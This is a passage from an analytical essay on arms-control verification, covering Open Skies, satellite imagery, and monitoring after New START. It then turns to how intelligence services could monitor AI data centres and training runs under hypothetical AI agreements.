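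The treaty allowed aircraft to carry only four types of sensor. Ordinary cameras and video cameras could show details no smaller than 30 centimetres, infrared sensors 50 centimetres, and radar 3 metres. Analysts could tell a tank from a truck but could not study the tank's design. The sensors had to be available for any party to buy, and other parties could examine an aircraft and its sensors before it flew. These limits removed one of the American objections to the satellite agency, because sharing the pictures revealed no secrets about the camera.

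Both the visiting country and the host received the pictures from a flight, and any other party could buy a copy. A small country could get a picture of a Russian or American base for little more than the cost of reproducing it, and could compare it with another party's copy if it suspected tampering. The treaty left interpretation to each government, so none had to trust the judgement of a central office, but a country without skilled interpreters had to train some or ask an ally for help.

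By 2020 the parties to the Open Skies Treaty had made more than 1,500 flights. The United States learned relatively little from the flights because its satellites already took better pictures, but many of its allies had no such satellites and learned more. The allies could also discuss the pictures openly with Russia, which had a copy of each one taken over its own territory. The treaty was fragile because the United States, whose participation mattered most to the other parties, had less to lose by leaving.

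The United States announced its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty in May 2020 and left that November. It complained that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and near the border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. Russia had also refused part of a flight over a military exercise in 2019. Russian officials denied breaking the treaty and complained about American limits on flights. Many European governments agreed with the United States about the Russian restrictions but regretted its withdrawal.

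Russia then asked the remaining parties to promise not to pass pictures of Russia to the United States and to let Russia keep photographing American bases in Europe. It did not receive the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021, about two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The others can still fly over one another, but Russia was the country most of them had wanted to observe.

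### What made sharing possible

The seismic network had the best start because scientists in many countries already knew how to exchange and read the data, and a government revealed few military secrets by joining. The CTBTO's data also have everyday uses, such as tsunami warnings and research on earthquakes and whale migration, which give a country a reason to keep its station running even though the treaty is not in force.

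Open Skies shows that governments will sometimes share pictures with real military value. They had no established scientific community to build on, but they made the arrangement tolerable by limiting the quality of the cameras, requiring advance notice, and allowing officials of the host country on the aircraft. The French satellite agency would have collected much more sensitive information. Its consent rule might have reassured a suspected state, but it offered nothing to the superpowers, which were expected to supply the pictures and would have lost their monopoly.

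All three projects needed the consent of the great powers, and scientific cooperation and harmless data made that consent easier to give. The United States and China let the world's seismologists monitor the ground at Lop Nur, but neither has ratified the treaty, which has so far kept inspectors out.

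## Have commercial satellites closed the gap?

France's plan for an international satellite agency depended on pictures that the superpowers would not hand over. Many states have since gained access to satellite pictures without such an agency, either by building reconnaissance satellites or by buying from private companies, which sell to almost anyone who can pay. A government without satellites can now count another country's missile silos or the submarines in its ports. But it can't buy intercepted missile signals or pictures as sharp as the best American ones. Its supply can also be cut off, as in 2026, when a major supplier stopped releasing pictures of a whole region at Washington's request.

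### More countries with their own satellites

France had relied on American pictures during the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to do so again. In 1995 it launched its first military reconnaissance satellite, Helios 1A, with Italy and Spain as partners. Israel launched its first operational spy satellite the same year, because it wanted early warning of war preparations in neighbouring countries and the United States had not always given it the pictures it asked for.

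Japan decided to build satellites after a North Korean rocket flew over it in August 1998, and launched the first two in 2003. India had failed to notice Pakistani troops moving into the mountains around Kargil in 1999. It launched an experimental satellite with a resolution of about a metre in 2001, and one with an Israeli radar that could image the ground through monsoon cloud in 2009. Germany, which had depended on American pictures during the Kosovo war of 1999, put five radar satellites into orbit between 2006 and 2008 and traded access to them for access to France's optical satellites.

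These countries wanted military warning and independence from Washington more than treaty verification. But a government with its own satellite images can check an ally's or a rival's claim, as the Americans did when Brezhnev told them about the Kalahari site. Egypt had no satellites in 1982, when two Egyptian writers complained about foreign reconnaissance. In 2019 it launched one with a resolution of about a metre.

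Small satellites have made it cheaper for states to acquire satellites of their own. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) reports that 75 countries besides the United States had nanosatellites, which weigh between 1 and 10 kilograms. Most of the world's nanosatellites belong to companies and universities. A nanosatellite is too small to hold the large mirror that a sharp picture requires. From a height of 500 kilometres, diffraction limits a 10-centimetre mirror to a resolution of about 3 metres, which is enough to notice a new building but not to identify a vehicle beside it.

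### What anyone can buy

France began selling pictures from its SPOT satellite in 1986, with a resolution of 10 metres. An American company offered one-metre pictures from 1999. Today the sharpest commercial optical satellites, which belong to the American company Maxar (now Vantor) and Europe's Airbus, have a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Both companies also use software to sharpen pictures to what they claim is the equivalent of 15 centimetres. Companies therefore now sell pictures sharp enough to find weapons and to identify them, the two tasks the UN experts had in mind for the French agency.

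Satellites also return much more often than they did during the Cold War. Planet Labs, a Californian company, photographs nearly all of the Earth's land every day at a resolution of 3 to 4 metres. Satellites that take sharper images cover less ground but can usually photograph a chosen site within a day if the sky is clear, and Maxar has advertised up to 15 passes a day over some latitudes. Commercial radar satellites, such as those of the Finnish company ICEYE, can image a site several times a day in any weather. In their sharpest modes they resolve about 25 centimetres over a small area.

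Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, reproduce a guide from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to the resolution that analysts need. It dates from 1996, but the objects have not changed much in size:

| Target | To detect it | To tell its general type | To tell similar types apart | To describe its size, layout and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships and submarines | 10–30 m | 4.5–6 m | 0.6–1.5 m | 0.3–1 m |
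| Aircraft | 4.5 m | 1.5 m | 1 m | 0.15 m |
| Missile sites | 3 m | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m |
| Vehicles | 1.5 m | 0.6 m | 0.3 m | 0.06 m |
| Nuclear weapon components | 2.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.3 m | 0.03 m |

According to this guide, a daily three-metre picture can reveal a missile site or a submarine at its pier. A 30-centimetre picture lets an analyst tell one missile launcher from another, for example by counting axles, but it is too coarse to show fine detail on an aircraft. B-52s that can carry nuclear weapons have a fin on each side that other B-52s lack, but the fin is only about 30 centimetres long, so it would fill a single pixel.

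Radar can also reveal things that no photograph shows. By comparing the signals from two passes over the same ground, an analyst can detect small changes in the surface, including the tracks of vehicles that have already left. Morić and Korda show tracks that ICEYE detected in this way near a Russian base at Yelnya before the invasion of Ukraine. The IAEA uses a similar technique to look for undeclared activity between observations at nuclear sites.

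The clearest success for commercial satellite images came in 2021, when several teams of private analysts announced within about two months that China was building hundreds of new missile silos. Silos are hard to hide because digging one the size of an American Minuteman silo, about 24 metres deep and 7.6 metres across, leaves a heap of some 1,100 cubic metres of earth. American intelligence had probably seen the Chinese silos already, but other governments could now look at them without asking the United States.

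### Counting weapons after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Since it expired in February 2026, no treaty has limited the two countries' strategic forces. Other states also lost information, because Washington and Moscow had stopped publishing the twice-yearly totals that the treaty required.

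A few months before the treaty expired, Morić and Korda proposed that the two governments keep its limits, either formally or through a political arrangement that needs no ratification, and verify them by satellite. They call the method "cooperative technical means" because each side would help the other's satellites see its weapons.

Each government would first declare the number, type and location of its launchers and warheads, and then report any changes. Analysts would compare these declarations with satellite pictures. Silos are easier to count because they do not move, as are submarines and bombers because they return to a few known bases. Mobile launchers are harder, so their owner would paint codes or simple markings on them and leave them in the open when satellites passed overhead.

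To check whether a launcher contained a missile, the inspecting side would choose a silo or docked submarine and a time for the host to open the hatch. Commercial pictures may not be good enough. In a picture of a submarine with its hatches open, taken at 30-centimetre resolution, Morić and Korda could see five bumps but could not tell whether they were missile canisters or protective seals. They think a picture at 10-centimetre resolution could settle such questions in good weather, especially if the host lit the inside of the silo or painted the missile's cover a distinctive colour. The host could try to load an empty silo between satellite passes, but loading a large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, and simulations suggest commercial satellites already return often enough to detect the loading.

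To let a satellite count the warheads, the host would remove the missile's nose cover and expose the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry the warheads back into the atmosphere. A satellite can't tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so the count would give only a maximum. The two sides could also agree to count each missile as carrying a fixed number of warheads. New START used a similar rule for bombers, counting each as one warhead whatever it carried.

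Satellites cannot continuously follow a launcher on patrol or look inside a weapons store. Russia also has an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 shorter-range nuclear weapons that New START never covered. Morić and Korda suggest laying metal chains or compacted sand across the roads to the stores, so that radar could show whether a lorry had crossed. They accept that somebody could still move a few weapons unnoticed.

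Their best evidence comes from the treaty's last years. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended New START, the State Department assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. But the United States used satellites and other intelligence that no company sells, and its assessment did not rule out smaller violations. The plan also needs both governments to accept limits again. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe the old limits for another year if the United States did too. Without such a commitment, a satellite count would describe the two arsenals, but there would be no violation to detect.

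### Proving restraint in public

Patton and Podvig, writing for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), propose a method called demonstrative verification, which needs no agreement with anyone. A state makes a public promise, publishes a procedure for proving that it is keeping the promise, and lets the world check with commercial satellites.

In the main example, a state with 300 silos promises to keep missiles in no more than 100 of them. It publishes a list of all 300 and makes a private list of 200 that are empty, then publishes a hash of each entry on the private list. A hash is a code computed from the entry. Nobody can work out the entry from the hash, but once the state reveals the entry, anyone can check that the two match. This prevents the state from secretly changing its list after seeing which silo it has to show.

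Under Patton and Podvig's proposal, a public source of random numbers would pick a silo every six months. They suggest the EuroMillions lottery or a University of Chile service that uses earthquake signals and Santiago public transport data. The draw would take place a day before the demonstration, which they consider too late to remove a missile. The state would then open the silo for satellites to photograph. Even if the pictures do not show the bottom, a cover that stays open for a long time is good evidence that the silo is empty, because missiles and warheads need a controlled environment. The state could also broadcast the opening live and paint a pattern beside the silo, so that a later satellite picture would confirm the location.

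Suppose the state secretly deploys 150 missiles. Only 150 silos are then empty, so a list of 200 different silos must include at least 50 loaded ones. Each draw has a 25 per cent chance of picking one of those. If the state never moves its missiles, its chance of being caught after *n* demonstrations is

1 − 0.75ⁿ

or about 68 per cent after two years. A more careful cheat would list 50 of the empty silos twice, so that every silo it might have to open really was empty. Patton and Podvig therefore draw two entries each time and reveal both, but they admit that this is unlikely to expose a duplicate. In this example the chance would be about 1 in 400 per draw, so the procedure needs a better safeguard before other states could rely on it.

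Patton and Podvig apply the same idea to stored warheads. A state could place concrete blocks or shipping containers in front of its bunkers, and anyone with radar images could check for signs that they had moved. Nobody yet knows how reliably radar would detect that a block had been moved and put back, and Patton and Podvig propose field experiments to find out.

Smaller states would gain more from this than from a count that two nuclear powers ran between themselves, because any government or university could check the draw and buy the pictures. But the state being checked would still choose what to demonstrate. A secret silo would not be on the list, and outsiders would have to find it the way private analysts found the Chinese silos.

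### What buyers still lack

A few companies sell data on the positions of radio transmitters, such as ships' radars, but no company openly sells intercepted military conversations or missile telemetry. Cold War analysts used telemetry to estimate missile payloads, which they could not do from photographs. New START required the United States and Russia to give each other telemetry from up to five launches a year, but did not require them to share it with other states.

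American government pictures are sharper than commercial ones. In August 2019 President Trump posted a classified picture of a failed Iranian missile launch on Twitter. Private analysts used the angle and the shadows to trace it to USA 224, an American reconnaissance satellite. The picture's resolution was 10 centimetres or finer, about three times finer than most high-resolution commercial satellites can achieve. In 2021 an American start-up, Albedo, received a licence to sell pictures of roughly that quality, though the licence does not guarantee that customers will get them.

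Interpreting satellite pictures still takes skill. Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues warned in *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* (2019) that private groups could misread them, because choosing and processing satellite data is difficult even for trained analysts. Many groups have little money, and some licences forbid them to publish the pictures they have bought. A smaller state can draw on such groups' expertise, but six of the eight listed in the paper are American, and the other two are in Britain and the Netherlands. Their conclusions may be sound, but a government in Africa or South Asia that relies on them still depends on foreigners to interpret the pictures.

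### When suppliers withhold pictures

Governments have long been able to interrupt the supply of commercial satellite pictures. In 2001 the United States bought exclusive rights to the sharpest commercial pictures of Afghanistan while it was bombing the country. In March 2025, during a dispute between the American and Ukrainian presidents over how to end the war with Russia, it suspended Ukraine's access to a government programme that supplied pictures from Maxar and other companies. Ukraine had become used to seeing the battlefield through American commercial satellites, and it lost much of that view for several days, until it agreed to a proposed ceasefire and the United States restored access.

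The restrictions during the 2026 war with Iran affected many more users. According to The Siasat Daily's *Planet Labs indefinitely withholds Iran war imagery after US request*, Planet Labs first delayed its pictures of the region by 96 hours, extended the delay to 14 days in March, and told customers on 4 April that it would withhold them indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do the same. The company's email, which The Free Press Journal quotes, described this as a request to act "voluntarily". Planet also had a commercial reason to agree, since the US government is one of its largest customers.

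The restricted area included all of Iran, the Gulf states and other conflict zones in the region, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. Planet would release individual pictures only if it considered them urgent or in the public interest. Other companies also imposed delays or tighter controls, though not all said that Washington had asked them to. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, which studies space security, told Space.com in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that this seemed to be the first time anyone had restricted pictures of such a large region.

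Planet's pictures had already been used as evidence against the US government, which wanted them withheld. On 28 February a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people. The pictures helped outsiders establish the extent of the damage. According to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), news organisations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible. Samson thought the new policy would limit the American public's understanding more than it would affect the fighting.

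By early July, Planet had begun restoring its pictures of the Middle East, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But in November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Trump administration was again pressing companies to withhold high-resolution pictures of conflict zones. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) also reported that pictures were withheld at Washington's request. On 2 December, the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reported official concern that Iran was using such pictures to aim accurately at American bases.

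That concern is reasonable, because an attacker can use a picture of a damaged base to check whether the last missile hit. But the same picture also shows everyone else what happened, and a government that wants to hide its losses or mistakes can give the same reason for withholding it. The restrictions also covered Iran, where verification faced the most serious problems. IAEA inspectors could not enter the country's bombed enrichment plants, so outsiders needed pictures of them more than usual.

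Vaynman argued in 2021 that the remaining American restrictions on commercial satellite images were effectively meaningless for intelligence purposes, because foreign companies did not have to obey them. This is probably still true for a government that can buy elsewhere. In April 2025 the State Department accused a Chinese company, Chang Guang, of supporting attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement on American interests. The company denied the accusation. But a smaller state that switches from an American supplier to a Chinese one still depends on a great power. It is safer if it can buy from companies in several countries that are unlikely to refuse it at the same time.

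### Better monitoring is also better spying

American officials worried that pictures useful to journalists could also help Iranian gunners. Arms control has the same problem, which Vaynman calls the transparency-security trade-off. An agreement has to let each side see enough to detect cheating, but not enough to gain a military advantage. Sometimes no arrangement can do both. For example, a state might have to reveal where its bases are to prove that they contain no banned weapons, which would give its rival a list of targets. It may then prefer an arms race to an agreement.

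Vaynman concludes that better satellites make states more willing to sign agreements, as long as the satellites need no permission. These satellites can photograph a base whether or not there is a treaty, so signing one exposes nothing new, and more agreements become possible as more weapons become visible from outside. Commercial pictures also make a deal easier to enforce, since the accuser can publish them without revealing secret equipment. But she warns that a state that knows exactly what commercial satellites can see may learn how to hide from them.

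The trade-off arises again when monitoring requires the host's help. Vaynman expects states to resist agreements that let foreign drones fly over their territory, because a drone can easily change course to look at something else. They may also distrust monitoring that uses AI, because the host cannot tell what the other side's software might extract from data that seems harmless.

Opening a silo for a satellite also requires the host's help. It is less intrusive than a drone flight, because the host controls what it uncovers and the satellite's distance limits the detail. But commercial satellites make it hard to show something to one country without showing it to others. A state might be willing to let its main rival count its warheads, but not a third country. This matters most to states with small arsenals, which depend more on secrecy to protect their weapons from a first strike. Morić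 and Korda note that China has traditionally seen arms control as a way for stronger powers to restrain it.

The proposed solution to this problem would leave smaller states out. The two sides would exchange the time and place of each display through secure channels and keep the display short. They could also store the bombers' identifying codes in a classified database. A smaller state could still buy a picture of the silo field, but it would show only closed silo doors unless the satellite happened to pass overhead during the display.

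## What could intelligence services learn about AI data centres and laboratories?

Missile treaties limited launchers because satellites could count them. Governments have not yet agreed what a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) should count, so researchers have worked from hypothetical limits. A treaty might limit AI compute, meaning the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the data centres that house them. It might limit the size of a training run, the weeks or months of calculation in which a model learns from data. It might also restrict the kind of research a laboratory does, for example by forbidding the wide release of a new model until tests show that it would not help people build weapons of mass destruction.

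An intelligence service can learn a good deal about compute from outside a country. It can learn less about training runs, and very little about research unless it intercepts a laboratory's communications or has a source on the staff.

### Which methods researchers have proposed

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, gave an early list of five methods that a government could use without the suspected state's permission: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. They called all five national technical means, using the term more broadly than in arms control. The SALT agreements protected satellites but did not require either side to tolerate informants. Most of the methods would detect buildings and equipment. By their account, only energy monitoring and whistleblowers could also reveal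 a forbidden training run inside a known data centre.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, added interception, cyber operations and the detection of underground construction. They thought governments could start using several of these methods within a year, since intelligence services already use them for other purposes. But they would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory onwards, and search for secret data centres as a supplement.

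*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives satellites an even smaller role, counting their images only as a supplement because a determined state could evade them. It describes six "layers" of verification, each of which might eventually be enough to check compliance by itself. One layer is national intelligence, which consists mainly of human sources, interception and hacking. The others, such as sensors attached to chips and interviews with staff, mostly need the host state's cooperation.

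The table sets out what each method could contribute.

| Source of evidence | Amount of AI compute | Size of a training run | Kind of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Buildings, cooling and power equipment at large sites | Whether a site is large enough | Nothing direct |
| Thermal images | Whether a site is giving off heat | Whether it was active for long enough | Nothing direct |
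| Electricity data | Rough capacity | A maximum number of operations | Nothing direct |
| Customs and financial records | Chips and equipment bought | Whether the buyer has enough chips | Nothing direct |
| Signals intelligence | Orders, deliveries and locations | Plans and computer logs | Plans, code and results |
| Human sources | Undeclared sites | What staff are training | What staff are working on |

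These three papers are based on published literature and conversations with experts, and none includes a test of the methods on a real target. For satellites, at least, better evidence comes from people who have used them to study data centres.

### What a satellite picture shows

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre usually has cooling equipment on its roof or around its walls. Analysts look for this equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, because a warehouse of the same size does not have all three.

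Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the most detailed public method for estimating a site's computing power from above. Analysts at Epoch AI, a research organisation, identify the type of cooling unit in a picture, then count the units and their fans. A statistical model, which they built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives the capacity of each unit. They then calculate the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing equipment:

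IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure implied by a permit for the site.

Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, and product specifications would allow an error of up to a factor of two. When the analysts compared the cooling model with other evidence, such as the number of chips at a site, its results were between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference values. This is a weak test, because they had adjusted the model using the same reference data.

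They can also misinterpret images. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausible for a building of that size. A smaller error of this kind might have gone unnoticed. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

To estimate a data centre's computing power from its electricity, an analyst also has to know which chips are inside, which a picture of the roof does not show. Epoch AI usually infers the type from the owner's known purchases and the date the building opened. Computing power per megawatt varies widely with the type of chip. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has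 about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power, or roughly 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 on 237 MW for Google's site, roughly 840 per megawatt, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in 2028, roughly 2,300 per megawatt. An analyst who measured Omaha's power correctly in 2028 but assumed it still had its 2026 chips would underestimate its compute by nearly two-thirds.

To find data centres, Epoch AI usually starts with company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases, and then studies each site using satellite images and permits. Its analysts read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched the county for them, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. They sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they noticed others belonging to Amazon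 and Microsoft.

In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its list of data centres covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent chance that the true share was between 30 and 79 per cent. Epoch AI deliberately concentrates on large, recent sites, mainly in the United States, so the compute missing from its list doesn't show that states are hiding data centres. An intelligence service would have secret sources and better satellites, but it would have to work in countries where local authorities don't put building permits online.

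Thermal images might help to show which buildings are in use, though even a perfect image would show only that the chips inside were running. Wasil and colleagues considered thermal images particularly promising because heat from so many chips is hard to mask. Scher and Thiergart suggested that a data centre might stand out by staying at nearly the same temperature all day, since its chips run constantly. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to learn when a site has started operating, but a foreign government could not fly a drone there without entering the other state's airspace. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 with a thermal resolution of up to 3.5 metres, fine enough to distinguish neighbouring large buildings.

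### A satellite study of two data centres

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) compares satellite images of two data centres with public statements by companies and a local utility. One was a 100 MW data centre that the Emirati company Khazna was building in Ajman. The other was Colossus, a working data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee. A trained imagery analyst used ordinary optical images, some of them free and with a resolution of only 10 metres, others sharp enough to show individual cooling units.

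At Ajman, the pictures were good enough to check Khazna's claims about construction. The company announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a picture from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier shows bare ground where part of the foundations should have been, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The analyst accepted that Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also said that the centre would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but it later gave a date of December 2026 for the first phase, which fitted the pictures much better.

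At Colossus, the analyst estimated that a new substation had a capacity of about 150 MW because it looked about the same size as a neighbouring one, for which the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW. The utility later said that it expected to supply an additional 150 MW, although the neighbouring substation was providing only 142 MW. The estimate was good, but it depended on a figure that the utility had already made public. For the whole site, Epoch AI's cooling method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, compared with an expected capacity of 300 MW. If an agreement had capped the site at 300 MW, that range could not have shown whether xAI was complying.

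The pictures were more decisive about outdoor equipment. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 show 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although xAI had permits for 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October shows 12. The Federation presents this as proof that overhead pictures can be used to check compliance with a legal limit. This worked because the turbines, like missile silos, could be counted from above, and the permits did not restrict what the chips indoors were computing.

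The study covered only two sites, and the analyst knew in advance what both were. It included no unidentified buildings, so it does not measure how often analysts would miss a data centre or mistake a factory for one. The analyst had also worked on Epoch AI's project, which supplied the pictures and the cooling estimate for Colossus, so that case is not an independent test of Epoch AI's method.

The Federation of American Scientists warns that finding even very large data centres from pictures alone may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too ordinary. It considers satellites better suited to following construction than to watching a finished site, where little may change except the number of cars outside. A picture taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of equipment the owner plans to install, but someone has to have taken it at the right time or bought it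 from a company that did.

### How large a site would a forbidden training run need?

Suppose that an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, an operation being one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. Wasil and colleagues put the largest runs of 2024 at about 10²⁵. A developer wants to carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations in secret in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Assume that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. These are reasonable figures for an H100, and Scher and Thiergart assume nearly the same electricity use, about 130 MW for 100,000 chips. The developer then needs:

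chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (8.64 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 29,000

power = 29,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 40 MW

This is a small site by 2026 standards. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. Those figures exclude cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a site's total power is typically about 1.3 times its IT power, so the 40 MW in the example corresponds to about 31 MW of IT power, or 3 per cent of New Carlisle's. If New Carlisle contained only chips like those in the example and used all of them on this one run, the run would take about three days.

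The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Case | Chips | Total power |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed above | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| The run takes 200 days | 14,500 | 20 MW |
| Each chip works twice as fast on the same power | 14,500 | 20 MW |
| Two years of more efficient chips | 11,300 | 16 MW |
| Two years of more efficient chips and training methods | 1,300 | 1.8 MW |

The same chip can work twice as fast if it uses less precise numbers. Epoch AI says that most leading developers now train with 8-bit numbers, for which an H100 has a theoretical maximum of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. A run that achieved 40 per cent of this maximum would need about half the chips and half the power.

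The last two rows use growth rates that Scher and Thiergart took from other researchers. Each year, chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before, and better training methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third. After two years, the developer could train an equally capable model with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well below the limit and so no longer forbidden. To keep restricting models of this ability, governments would have to lower the limit, and intelligence services would then have to find a site of less than 2 MW instead of one of 40 MW.

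Even the original site would be too small for the best public methods. Epoch AI generally includes a data centre only if it will have at least 100 MW of IT power when complete, though it accepts smaller ones outside the United States. The Federation's study concerned sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 MW, and say most data centres contain no AI chips. They think searching for buildings might work if governments were worried only about sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but the example needs 29,000.

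The developer might not need to put all the chips at one site either. Google has trained versions of its Gemini model across several data centres, and researchers are finding ways to reduce how much data such sites have to exchange. With 5,000 H100s at each site, the developer in the example would need six sites. If splitting the work meant using 30 per cent more chips, it would need eight, each drawing between 6 and 7 MW. By Scher and Thiergart's comparison, 6 MW is about what 5,500 American homes use.

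An agreement that restricted only the most powerful models at any given time would be easier to monitor. Their developers would probably still want the largest sites, because more compute makes a model more capable, other things being equal. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Buildings of that kind would be hard to hide from satellites, although an agreement might encourage a government to spread its chips among less conspicuous ones.

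### Electricity, customs and money

Intelligence services can use electricity data to estimate the largest training run a site could have completed. In the example, 40 MW for 100 days comes to about 97 million kilowatt-hours. A site with those chips could not have completed the run on half that electricity, but using the full amount would not show that it had, because the chips could have been doing something else. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could steal data from the electricity grid or measure activity on it. They compare this with economists' use of China's energy consumption to question its reported growth. But a data centre may share its supply with other large users or generate its own, and they expect rough measurements to reveal only large violations.

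Customs records are more useful for estimating how many chips a country has. If imports of AI chips rise far beyond what its declared data centres need, other governments have a reason to ask where the chips went. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 plants in the world make the most advanced chips, so it is easier to follow a chip from the start than to find it later. However, companies had already sold millions of chips by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they were. Customs records also omit chips that a country makes for itself.

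The example's 29,000 chips would be hard to notice among total sales. Baker and colleagues report an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. The secret project would therefore need less than 2 per cent of one year's supply of that model, and an error of that size in a national inventory would not be unusual.

A new site would also be expensive. Epoch AI estimates a cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $1.2 billion in the example. Banks could report unusual purchases of chips, and investigators could compare the payments with customs records. These checks would probably work better against a company than against a government, which can place a billion dollars in a secret budget and buy through intermediaries. The developer might also use chips it already had, which would leave no new purchase for banks or customs officers to notice.

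### One building, many possible uses

Epoch AI notes that the same data centres may be used for experiments, for training and for running finished models. The chips, cooling and power supply can be the same in each case. A data centre used to answer millions of customers' questions today could be used to train a new model tomorrow, and its roof would look the same in satellite photographs.

A picture often does not even show who is using the chips. AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Amazon and Oracle, and they frequently keep the arrangements secret. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as "speculative". For the first Colossus site, it now lists SpaceXAI, the current name of Musk's AI company, as the owner and Anthropic as the user, a change of user that a picture of the roof would not necessarily show.

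Power use might show what kind of computing a data centre is doing. Training often keeps chips busier than answering questions does, and several research teams have correctly identified types of computing from measurements such as power use, though nobody in their experiments was trying to mislead them. As Scher and Thiergart point out, a state controls the software on its own chips, so it could make the measurements look innocent if it accepted slower training. Baker and colleagues judge such readings too coarse to confirm compliance with rules on particular kinds of training or use. More precise readings would need instruments next to the chips, which the host would have to allow.

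Photographs of closed missile silos left a similar doubt about their contents. But a silo holds at most one missile, so the number of silos was a useful limit on the number of missiles in them. The size of a data centre also limits what its owner can do there, but for the largest sites this limit is too high to be of much use. A site that could finish the forbidden run in three days could spend the rest of the year on permitted work. An intelligence service that knew the site's exact power could not tell from that alone whether the run had taken place.

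### Interception and informants

Unlike a missile test, a training run sends out no telemetry for listening posts to record. The chips exchange data through cables, mostly inside one building, so a distant antenna has little to pick up. An intelligence service would have to intercept messages about the run or break into the computers involved. Scher and Thiergart suggest concentrating on AI developers, data centres and chip makers. If the developer used several sites, the traffic between them might provide another clue, but encryption would hide its content.

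A successful interception could reveal information that images cannot. A project plan might state the purpose of a run, and the computer logs might record how many operations it used. The same access could let the intelligence service copy the model itself, along with research of great commercial or military value. The state under observation could not tell whether the service was checking compliance with a treaty or stealing. It might accept a rule against interfering with satellites, as the Soviet Union did in 1972, but it would be very unlikely to promise to leave its laboratories open to hackers.

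Human sources may be easier to find, because leading AI models have involved many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers had named in their technical papers:

| Model | Developer | Contributors named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 287, not counting Microsoft staff |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 529 |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 1,254 |

The totals are not strictly comparable, and they probably leave out many people who built and maintained the data centres or worked for suppliers. Any of them might notice something and tell a foreign government, out of conscience or for money. Trying to hide a data centre from satellites could increase the risk of a leak, since an unusual building may require specialist contractors who would not otherwise have known about the project.

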